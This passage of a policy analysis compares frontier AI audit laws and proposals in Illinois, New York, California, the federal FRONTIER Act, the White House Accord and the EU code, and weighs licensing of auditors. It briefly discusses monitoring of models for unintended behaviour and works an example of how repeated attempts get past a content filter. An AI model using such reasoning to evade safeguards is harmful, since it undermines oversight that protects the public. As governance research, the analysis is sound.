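Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. California's July 2025 draft would have kept auditors' summaries confidential, so Illinois will give the public far more information about both developers and auditors. If an auditor praises a company shortly before a serious failure, outsiders will be able to read what the auditor examined.

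The developer chooses what to redact. It can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. Officials who ask for the report also receive a redacted version. The act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests its drafters expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during a lawsuit. Unlike the California draft, the act doesn't require the auditor to send anything to the state directly.

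The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to have an audit or violates its own framework. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit, the lowest level that systematically compares policy with practice, costs at least $1 million. A developer's first penalty for skipping the audit might therefore be no more than the cost of the audit, although the developer would also face bad publicity and a higher maximum penalty the next time.

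The main legal effect of a poor audit result is to give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its framework. A poor result does not by itself stop the developer from releasing a model.

### What the companies wanted

Anthropic helped to shape the audit clause. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, from the local news site Rewind 93.5, reports that late amendments addressed concerns from the company, Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project and the emergency management agency. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. Legislators also moved a starting date from 2027 to 2028. It isn't clear which of these changes Anthropic requested.

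OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that the company's AI policy was now focused on passing a series of similar state laws. A company that operates in every state benefits from matching rules, so this strategy is not evidence of how much OpenAI values the audit.

In September, Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said third-party auditing already had support from both large AI developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

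### New York's state office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act included an audit duty when the legislature passed it in 2025, before Illinois required audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow California's model, and the amended act has no audit duty. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the act with California's law as generally requiring developers to assess and disclose their risks, and treats independent verification as the new element in Illinois.

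When Hochul signed the act, she announced a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office is to assess large frontier developers and publish annual reports.

A public office doesn't depend on a developer to rehire it, so it avoids the conflict of interest that Illinois leaves in place. One office can also compare all the developers, while each Illinois auditor may see only one. New York has only a handful of large developers to assess, whereas the flag state official who told IMO's panel that a government office could never keep up with a whole fleet was thinking of thousands of audits.

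The office is more likely to struggle with expertise. It will compete for staff with companies that can pay much more, and officials who hope to work for a developer later may be reluctant to criticize it. To audit developers, the office would also need access to their internal evidence. If it could examine only what developers publish and file, it could judge whether a framework looked adequate but would have trouble establishing whether the developer followed it.

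### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. The bill would require an audit of compliance and a separate review of adequacy, which would apply to developers of different sizes.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
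| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Review required | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit and continuing review of adequacy |

These thresholds would cover some companies that Illinois leaves out. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors, spent $2 billion on training models and earned only $80 million would count as large under the federal bill. Illinois would count it as large only if its annual revenue exceeded $500 million. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute would go further and require audits of all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

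#### The compliance audit

The federal compliance audit closely follows the Illinois clause, including its rules on conflicts, payment and the contents of the report. There are several differences:

- The auditor examines compliance with the framework, and not with the other duties in the same section of the bill.
- The auditor has a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents.
- The auditor must follow generally accepted "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". This avoids the accounting term but still depends on general acceptance.
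- A developer that redacts a published document must send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so at least one official would see what the public can't.
- The maximum penalty is $1 million for each day that a violation continues. A developer that went a whole year without a required audit could owe up to $365 million.

The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for frameworks, which neither California nor Illinois has. A compliance audit is more useful if a developer can't pass it by promising very little in its framework.

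#### The review of adequacy

The federal bill would also require a very large developer to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a term that California's SB 813 uses too. The IVO, licensed by the Under Secretary, would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

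On a simple reading, a model passes if

*B* > *pL*,

where *B* is its expected benefit, *p* the chance that it contributes to a catastrophe and *L* the loss if it does. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. A verifier who estimated the chance at 0.5% would approve it, and one who estimated 5% would not. Current tests can't reliably tell these estimates apart. The formula also lets a more useful model be more dangerous. If the benefits were worth $100 billion, the same model could pass with a chance of catastrophe just under 10%.

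This is still a direct test of adequacy, which the Illinois act lacks. An auditor following that act can approve a lax framework if the developer obeys it, whereas an IVO would have to report that the framework was too weak.

The bill also addresses some of the problems with auditors that developers choose. To get a license, an organization would have to submit its proposed methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Once licensed, it would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer would not see the findings first. The person leading the assessment would have to certify that the report omits nothing material.

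The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO that departed seriously from its methods, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Most unusually, an IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer then failed to make. This would raise *L*, the auditor's loss from a false report in the earlier inequality. It might also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

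The developer would still choose its IVO, and the market would have very few customers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry. The adequacy review would begin only once an IVO with spare capacity had held a license for a year, so the law would not require developers to hire reviewers who didn't exist. California's draft tried to solve the same problem by setting a start date several years ahead.

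#### What happens after a bad assessment

If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Violating the bill's emergency provisions carries a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Among the new US audit laws and proposals, only this one links an outside reviewer's finding so directly to a power to stop a model, much as a ship can lose its certificate after a major non-conformity.

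Many serious weaknesses will not threaten an imminent catastrophe. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies correct such weaknesses early. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves it to developers to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a high-risk model, although they have a strong incentive to release it. The IVO's assessment would make that judgment harder to hide, but the developer would still make the initial decision.

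#### The effect on state audits

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The bill's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that he and Trahan want a uniform national standard instead of a patchwork. If Congress passed this version quickly, the Illinois audit duty might never take effect.

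The sponsors' plans have changed more than once. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that their June 2026 draft would have required audits twice a year by state-licensed IVOs and shielded those IVOs from liability. The draft would have preempted state laws for three years, while the July bill sets no end date. In November, Trahan published a new summary under which states could keep stricter laws, but no bill text had followed by November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing that month. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will have to start again in a Congress that AP expects Democrats to control.

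A developer could comply with the Illinois act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, which would avoid duplicate rules. One condition is that the federal document requires independent third-party audits at least as demanding as those in Illinois.

### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on September 29, 2026. The two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

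The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behavior, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's wording.

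An auditor would have to see the controls in use, not just read documents. But the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it intends its monitoring to catch only the most obvious attacks, the auditor can confirm that the monitoring works as intended even though other attacks get through. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a method of testing. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, so the companies under review will help decide what counts as a good review.

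The auditor reports to an independent board committee, which is better than reporting to the managers whose work the auditor is criticizing. But the accord's four layers include no promise to publish the findings or send them to the government.

#### The December commitments

The signatories met administration officials on December 3, 2026, to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from a White House statement:

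- By December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for implementing internal controls. The controls include checks that models don't access digital systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, the companies will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same day, each company will "aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

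The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditors will examine. Early hiring could be useful if the auditors help make the standards testable. It could also create a conflict of interest, because an auditor who helped design a company's controls would later assess them, like a TUR planner who certifies a plan he or she wrote.

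Four weeks is also very little time to find a new auditor and negotiate access, so some companies may use evaluators they already have. METR's team at Anthropic and the four organizations at OpenAI might satisfy a promise to work with an "auditor or evaluator", even though none of OpenAI's four is checking whether the company follows its own framework. The accord would then change little at those two companies, but it could still matter at signatories that have no outside evaluators.

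The accord probably would not meet the Illinois test for an equivalent federal rule, because it is voluntary and the test requires a federal document that mandates audits.

### External evaluators under the EU code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, focuses more on models than on companies. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can go without external evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified.

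The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators that worried California's legislators. It also gives developers less reason to help end that shortage, since they are excused if they search for an evaluator and fail to find one. An external evaluator under the code could discover that a safeguard fails, which an Illinois compliance audit might miss. However, the evaluator would not necessarily learn whether the developer had followed its framework.

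### The regimes compared

| Regime | Object of review | Payer | Reviewer's access | Publication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the framework and related duties, and internal controls | Developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million, if the developer breaks its framework or has no audit |
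| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, assessed by a state office | No hired auditor | Depends on what the office can obtain | Annual reports by the office | State can seek civil penalties for breaches of the act |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | Compliance with the framework, and internal controls | Developer | Materials, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
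| FRONTIER Act, IVO review (proposed) | Adequacy of the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards | Developer hires the IVO | Unredacted materials, staff and systems | Reports to the Under Secretary and the developer | Daily penalties for violations, and a possible emergency order if the risk is imminent |
| White House Accord | Whether controls operate as intended | Company hires the auditor | Left to each company and its auditor | None promised, but findings go to a board committee | None in law |
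| EU code of practice | Systemic risks of the model | Developer arranges the evaluation | Enough to carry out the tests | Results go to the EU's AI Office | Code is voluntary, but the AI Act allows fines |

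## Licensing, registering or designating AI auditors

Illinois will require audits from 2028 but leaves each developer to decide whether its auditor is competent. California took the opposite approach in September 2026, when it adopted rules for AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. A state can control who does this work in three main ways:

- Registration puts auditors on a public list. The state knows who they are and can remove those who break its rules, but it doesn't test their ability.
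- Designation means that the state approves particular organizations after examining their applications. Others can often still do similar work without that approval.
- Licensing prohibits people or organizations from doing the work until they have proved their competence.

TUR planners in effect hold a license, because only they can certify a standard toxics plan, while most ship auditors work for organizations that a flag state has designated.

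### The registry in AB 1405

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, California is the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

As enacted, California's AB 1405 prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029, unless they have registered with the state's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an audit of whether they do would probably count. A test of whether a model can hack a bank probably would not, unless it were part of such an audit.

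The act would also cover auditors outside frontier AI, such as a firm that checks an employer's controls on hiring software, if state law requires those controls. Frontier auditors may therefore make up only a small part of the registry.

To register, an auditor must provide:

- its name, contact details and a description of its services in at most 500 words;
- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
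- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies and gives the basis for any claims about how accurate or reliable its methods are.

The agency publishes this information, except for trade secrets the auditor has redacted from its procedure. It must also publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement. An auditor with no certifications can apparently register by leaving that part blank, since the act requires no examination or minimum experience. The act does require each audit team as a whole to have the necessary knowledge and skills, but the agency doesn't check this before the auditor starts work.

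#### Independence

AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules than the Illinois audit law. An auditor cannot take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not by itself break this rule, so the developer can still choose and pay its auditor.

Auditors also can't review their own work, so a firm that designed a developer's incident-reporting procedure could not later audit it. Massachusetts, by contrast, lets planners certify plans they wrote.

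Two rules cover people who move between developers and auditors. An audit firm can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Individuals also can't seek or accept a job with the developer while they are taking part in the audit, but they can as soon as it ends. Earlier drafts of the bill addressed the temptation to please a future employer by making auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking such a job, but legislators dropped that rule.

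Licensed accountants and accounting firms can instead meet the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's own standards, as long as the report covers the subjects that AB 1405 requires. These accountants have proved that they understand auditing, and their professional code requires competence and due care. But an accounting license is not evidence that someone can judge a test of whether an AI model can help build biological weapons.

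#### Reports and records

The auditor's report must cover the audit's scope, objectives and results, and include the documents that support the results. If the auditor finds a deficiency, the report must, where appropriate, describe measures that would reasonably address it. The auditor must also report whether the client has followed any internal safety standards within the audit's scope.

The auditor must disclose in the report anything within the scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. For example, they would have to disclose a material gap left by a developer's refusal to let them test a model without its safeguards. The act gives auditors no right to demand access, whereas Illinois entitles them to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

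Auditors must keep the report and supporting evidence for at least ten years, which could allow a regulator to reconstruct a bad audit long afterwards. Illinois, however, lets a developer prevent its auditor from keeping copies of documents. A firm auditing the same developer under both laws might have trouble complying with both.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the client, but not to the state or the public. It therefore makes reports easier to compare only for people who can obtain them.

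#### Discipline

Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may investigate. An auditor can't punish its employees for reporting a violation they reasonably suspect. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove an auditor from the registry after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. For accountants, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates and reports its findings to the agency.

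From 2029, removal from the register will be a serious penalty because an unregistered firm can't sell covered audits. But the agency may rarely hear about lenient audits. The public won't normally see the reports, and a client has little reason to complain that its auditor was too generous. The auditor's own staff are probably the best source of information about this. The act doesn't require routine inspections of auditors' work or second checks like those in Gujarat.

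### Voluntary verification organizations under SB 813

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary status called independent verification organization (IVO). According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an IVO is an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated for its expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. Companies, universities and nonprofits can apply. An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use.

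The agency has to write the criteria for designation. It must at least consider whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system or model in operation;
- has staff with enough technical expertise;
- can identify and manage conflicts of interest;
- is independent of the companies it assesses, and does not depend on them for its operations or management.

An IVO may accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. As in Illinois, the company could still switch to a more lenient IVO the next year.

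The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, misrepresentations, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because an IVO might hold details of a model's weaknesses that criminals could use.

After its first 12 months, each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its standards, methods and governance, and on changes in funding that affect its independence. These reports would help officials compare IVOs' methods, but they don't have to include what an IVO found at any developer.

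The act states that developers don't have to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to operate in California. AB 1405 doesn't require either one, so California still has no equivalent of the Illinois audit requirement.

#### How the bill changed

SB 813 began as a much more ambitious plan to let private organizations certify AI models. Fathom, the nonprofit that also supports the FRONTIER Act, sponsored it.

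| Version | Who would approve the organizations | What the organizations would do | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI version, 2025 | Attorney general, for three years at a time | Certify models and applications, and withdraw certificates | Certification would be a defense to liability |
| Later version, 2025 | Attorney general | The same | A court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise |
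| January 2026 | A new AI standards commission | Carry out their own plans for reducing AI risk | No special effect |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | Assess whether systems substantially exceed minimum requirements | No liability solely for failing to meet a published standard |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks and identify suitable methods | An audit is relevant but does not settle the case |

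Suppose criminals use a certified model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer. Under the first version, the developer could have defeated the claim by showing that the model was certified at the time. Under the second, the hospital could have won only by proving that the developer was careless despite the certificate. Under the final law, the court can consider the audit along with everything else the developer did.

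The original defense would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the easiest certifier. The final law reduces both incentives, and developers may have little reason to pay for an IVO unless another law requires one or an insurer or customer asks for one.

The lawsuit clause is also unclear. It applies to an audit "performed in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter", without specifying that an IVO must perform it. The enacted law mainly directs the agency to write criteria for choosing IVOs, so it isn't certain which auditing standards a court would recognize. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but acknowledges that the exact meaning is unclear.

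The June 2026 draft was more specific about standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a seven-member commission would have published minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for safety beyond the legal minimum. Its members would have included the attorney general, the president of the Board of Accountancy, and representatives of AI businesses, workers, academia and civil society. The committee called IVOs "effectively super-auditors" because they would have assessed systems against the advanced standards.

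That draft's criteria for IVOs also included the ability to verify that a system's risk was appropriate for its purpose, given the likelihood and severity of possible harms. The enacted law's criteria cover only the ability to assess the risks and identify suitable methods. The law also dropped the commission and instead has the agency consult working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. California thus moved away from having an organization that could judge adequacy against a state standard.

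### What the governor brought forward

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which set earlier deadlines for the agency.

| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the requirements and criteria for IVOs | January 1, 2028 | May 1, 2027 |
| Open the registry of AI auditors | January 1, 2029 | December 1, 2027 |
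| Prohibit covered audits by unregistered auditors | January 1, 2029 | Not mentioned |

The order can speed up the agency's work, but it does not make registration compulsory any sooner. For 13 months, auditors should be able to register voluntarily. Illinois audits begin in the second month, so developers could use the registry to find candidates for the first audits, although a listing would not prove that an auditor was qualified.

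Newsom also ordered the agency to consult national experts and recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by November 16. The agency had to consider whether IVOs should work inside large developers' laboratories, and whether they should verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers produce. Either measure could bring voluntary verification close to a compulsory audit.

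#### The November recommendations

The agency's report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", proposed a licensing system. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set binding standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed IVOs would turn these standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The executive order had asked about verification under standards that an IVO considered adequate. The report recommended that the state set the baseline instead, so that developers could not seek out the IVO with the weakest standards.

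The state could also revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors felt "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them. A license alone would not remove that pressure. The report recommends that officials consider assigning auditors to developers, as Gujarat does for pollution audits.

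Another recommendation is to add a surcharge to the fees developers pay auditors and use the money for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Researchers and new auditors might benefit from access to it. But a surcharge based on fees would be higher for a thorough audit than for a quick one, which would give developers another reason to prefer quick audits.

Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich were the four outside experts who advised on the report, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Their recommendations need legislation. Wiblin, who supports the plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that incoming governor Xavier Becerra has pledged to follow through, that the Legislature returns on December 7, 2026, and that a court challenge is possible.

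### Proposals for an auditing profession

California's recommendations and the licensing part of the FRONTIER Act apply to organizations. Other proposals also focus on organizations or the conditions under which they work.

Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. The paper calls for high standards for auditors, so that audits do not become a checkbox exercise or fall behind the industry. It also calls for the number of audit providers to grow quickly without a loss of quality. These aims can conflict, because a demanding entry test could exclude weak auditors but also delay capable ones while existing firms took all the work. The paper's AI Assurance Levels are a partial alternative to such a test, because they show how thorough an audit was,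 whoever carried it out.

A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report argues that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". It also warns that rules adopted too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. A registry is easier to revise than a full licensing system, but it does less to prevent harm in the meantime.

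Anthropic wants a law requiring certain developers to engage at least one "qualified independent evaluator" within six months of enactment, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and could ask relevant questions. It would then publish a review covering the quality of the developer's analysis and whether the redactions were appropriate. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns. Hiding a bad result could be harder under these terms than under AB 1405, even if the evaluator held no state credential.

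A 2026 Virginia act directed a legislative commission to study a framework for IVOs and, if it recommended one, to evaluate whether the state could license them. The General Assembly asked for the findings by November 1, 2026.

None of these proposals includes an examination for individual AI auditors like the one for TUR planners. AB 1405 lets individuals register, but registration is not evidence of skill. A license for organizations could require a certain number of qualified staff, but someone would still have to define "qualified".

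After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the firms that audit US public companies, inspects their work and can penalize them. A similar board for AI auditors could repeat parts of selected audits and publish how often firms made serious mistakes. Its inspectors could find a lenient audit without waiting for someone to report it. The commission in SB 813's June draft would have written standards and procedures for suspending auditors, but the bill did not require routine inspections.

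### What an examination might test

An examination on frontier AI frameworks could draw its topics from the eight skills that Massachusetts requires of TUR planners and from the rest of a planner's job.

| What a TUR planner judges | What an AI framework reviewer would judge | Possible examination task |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the flow diagram matches the plant | Whether the framework covers all the developer's frontier models and how its staff use them | Compare a list of disclosed models with computing records, and identify what is missing |
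| Whether the figures for chemical use are sound | Whether test results support the developer's conclusion about a model | Find errors in the scoring of a set of test results |
| Whether the plant looked for alternatives | Whether the developer considered other safeguards | Identify an obvious safeguard that a draft framework ignores |
| Whether a change would work technically | Whether a safeguard would work against a determined user | Estimate how often someone could get past a filter by trying repeatedly |
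| How a change would affect costs | Whether cost is a fair reason to reject a safeguard | Find an expense or saving that the developer left out |
| How a change would affect workers' health | Whether a safeguard would create another risk | Explain how to give outside testers access without making theft of the model easier |
| Whether a change would comply with other laws | Whether the framework meets the laws that apply to it | Decide which incidents the developer must report, to whom and by when |

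In a scoring task, the candidate might read that a model passed 28 of 40 hacking tests, a rate of 70%. The developer's framework requires extra safeguards at 80%, so the developer concluded that the model doesn't need them. But the logs show that eight of the 12 failures occurred because the test software crashed. Without those eight tests, the model passed 28 of 32, or 87.5%. A good candidate would not accept the developer's conclusion until it had repeated the failed tests.

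The filter task could also have a clear answer. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and a user can make 50 attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

A candidate should recognize that a safeguard that blocks 95% of attacks can still be weak. The candidate should also question the assumption that attempts are independent, because a user who learns from each failure may succeed more often than that assumption predicts.

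Tasks like these test whether someone can find mistakes in a developer's reasoning. An examination would have more trouble testing whether they can judge where a capability threshold should be, because experts still disagree about that. Examiners could ask candidates to explain the arguments for a threshold and what evidence would change their minds, but could not fairly fail someone for choosing a different threshold.

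No single person is likely to know enough about biology, cybersecurity, machine learning and corporate governance to do a complete audit. AB 1405 addresses this by requiring the team as a whole to be competent. An examination for the lead auditor could therefore focus on gathering evidence, drawing samples, handling conflicts and recognizing when the team needs a specialist. Specialists could qualify through work in their own fields.

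A written exam also wouldn't show whether someone would report an unwelcome finding to a client who pays millions of dollars. Practical exercises could test how candidates respond to pressure, but only the rules on payment and oversight can change how much auditors stand to lose by being honest.

### The case for a credential

A common credential could make audits easier to compare. If all lead auditors learned the same way to draw a sample and define a material breach, their reports on similar developers would be more likely to reach similar conclusions. AB 1405 helps a little by prescribing what reports must contain. But ship auditors differ widely in how often they report problems, which suggests that approved organizations can still apply very different standards or see very different clients.

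Credentialing individual auditors would also let the state revoke the credentials of careless ones. If a registered firm loses its status, its staff can move to another firm and continue auditing. Massachusetts can suspend one planner without closing the consultancy where she works. This power would be useful only if the regulator examined enough audits to find careless work.

The effect on the supply of auditors is less certain. A recognized qualification could persuade security specialists, accountants and scientists to train for work they would otherwise consider too uncertain. It could also help a new firm without a reputation show that its staff are competent. Massachusetts built up a supply of planners through a short course and examination, but it also required plants to buy certifications, whereas California's voluntary IVO status doesn't guarantee any customers.

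### The case against a credential

An industry can gain control of the rules for its own auditors. SB 813's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, who know how the systems work but also have a stake in what auditors ask. The groups will also include safety experts, and the agency makes the final decision. Excluding developers would deprive the agency of useful knowledge, so it would be better to publish their proposals and let outsiders criticize them.

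The small number of experts makes the problem harder to avoid. Singer and colleagues disclose that, since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show how easily people in this field go between advising on regulation, working for a regulator and working for regulated companies, though they are not evidence that the report was biased.

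Credentials can also protect established firms from competition. In August 2025, officials estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted law lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the registry. If the estimate still held and fees covered the full cost, 100 registered auditors would pay an average of $50,000 to $100,000 a year, and 1,000 would pay an average of $5,000 to $10,000. A large accounting firm could afford either amount more easily than a university team or a new nonprofit. The state could reduce the problem by charging small auditors less or paying some of the cost.

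Access to computing can be a larger obstacle than a fee. METR used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) connects this figure with the debate over SB 813. A small auditor might have to accept similar help from the company it was investigating. Public computing or a common fund might reduce that dependence, but a credential would not.

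Official approval can also encourage box-ticking. A firm may write an impressive operating procedure for the registry and then follow it only on paper, as some ship crews do with their safety systems. Candidates may memorize the answers examiners expect. An examination that used unfamiliar logs and flawed frameworks would be harder to pass this way, but it would cost more to write and mark.

Some of what candidates learn will soon be out of date. A TUR planner renews certification every two years. If an AI developer released a new model every three months, it would release eight in that time, and new ways to get around safeguards would appear too. The law may also change. California's November report recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Principles of evidence and sampling change much more slowly, so an examination could concentrate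 on them and leave recent technical developments to annual training.

#### Whether the science is ready

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) raises objections that apply to every kind of credential. It argues that it is still very hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to measure, that it is difficult to predict how others will use or misuse a system, and that people disagree about which risks matter most and how those risks might arise. Because CDT also sees possible benefits in outside assessment, its objections support careful design more than leaving developers to assess themselves.

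One reply is that many parts of a compliance audit don't depend on a mature science of evaluation. An auditor can check whether a test took place before a release without proving that the test measured the right thing. This would justify a credential in compliance auditing, as long as nobody presented it as proof that the holder can judge whether a model is safe.

In 2024, Anthropic said it expected some form of outside testing to become a legal requirement. It also said that nobody yet knew which standards would be appropriate, and that the way to learn was to build a prototype and study the results. By June 2026, its chief executive was calling for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Practical experience could help with CDT's concern about measurement, especially if auditors had to publish their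 methods and mistakes. It would do less to settle disagreements about which risks matter most, because these are partly about values.

SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, and AB 1405 requires auditors to disclose the limits of each audit. Both rules suit an immature field, and they support starting with registration and designation, then adding examinations as particular skills become easier to test. They give less support to a full license that would exclude everyone who failed an examination based on disputed methods.

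### How many auditors are needed

The existing workforces differ greatly in size and in the amount of work they have to do.

| Field | Workforce or activity | Firms or ships to check |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts toxics plans | More than 1,000 people trained and certified over the life of the program | About 600 facilities in 2008, with a plan due every two years |
| Ship safety, one large recognized organization | 21,696 ship audits from 2019 to 2023, or about 4,300 a year | Thousands of ships |
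| Frontier AI | A few hundred people at specialized assessment organizations, including government staff | A few large developers |

The Massachusetts total includes people who have since retired or stopped certifying plans, so the number of active planners is lower. The shipping figure counts audits instead of people. If each auditor completed 50 ship audits a year, the organization would need about 87 full-time auditors, but the real number depends on travel, audit length and how many staff also do other surveys.

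Frontier AI has far more assessors per developer than Massachusetts has planners per plant. If five developers each needed a team of ten for six months, auditing all five every year would take the equivalent of 25 full-time assessors. A few hundred assessors should be enough.

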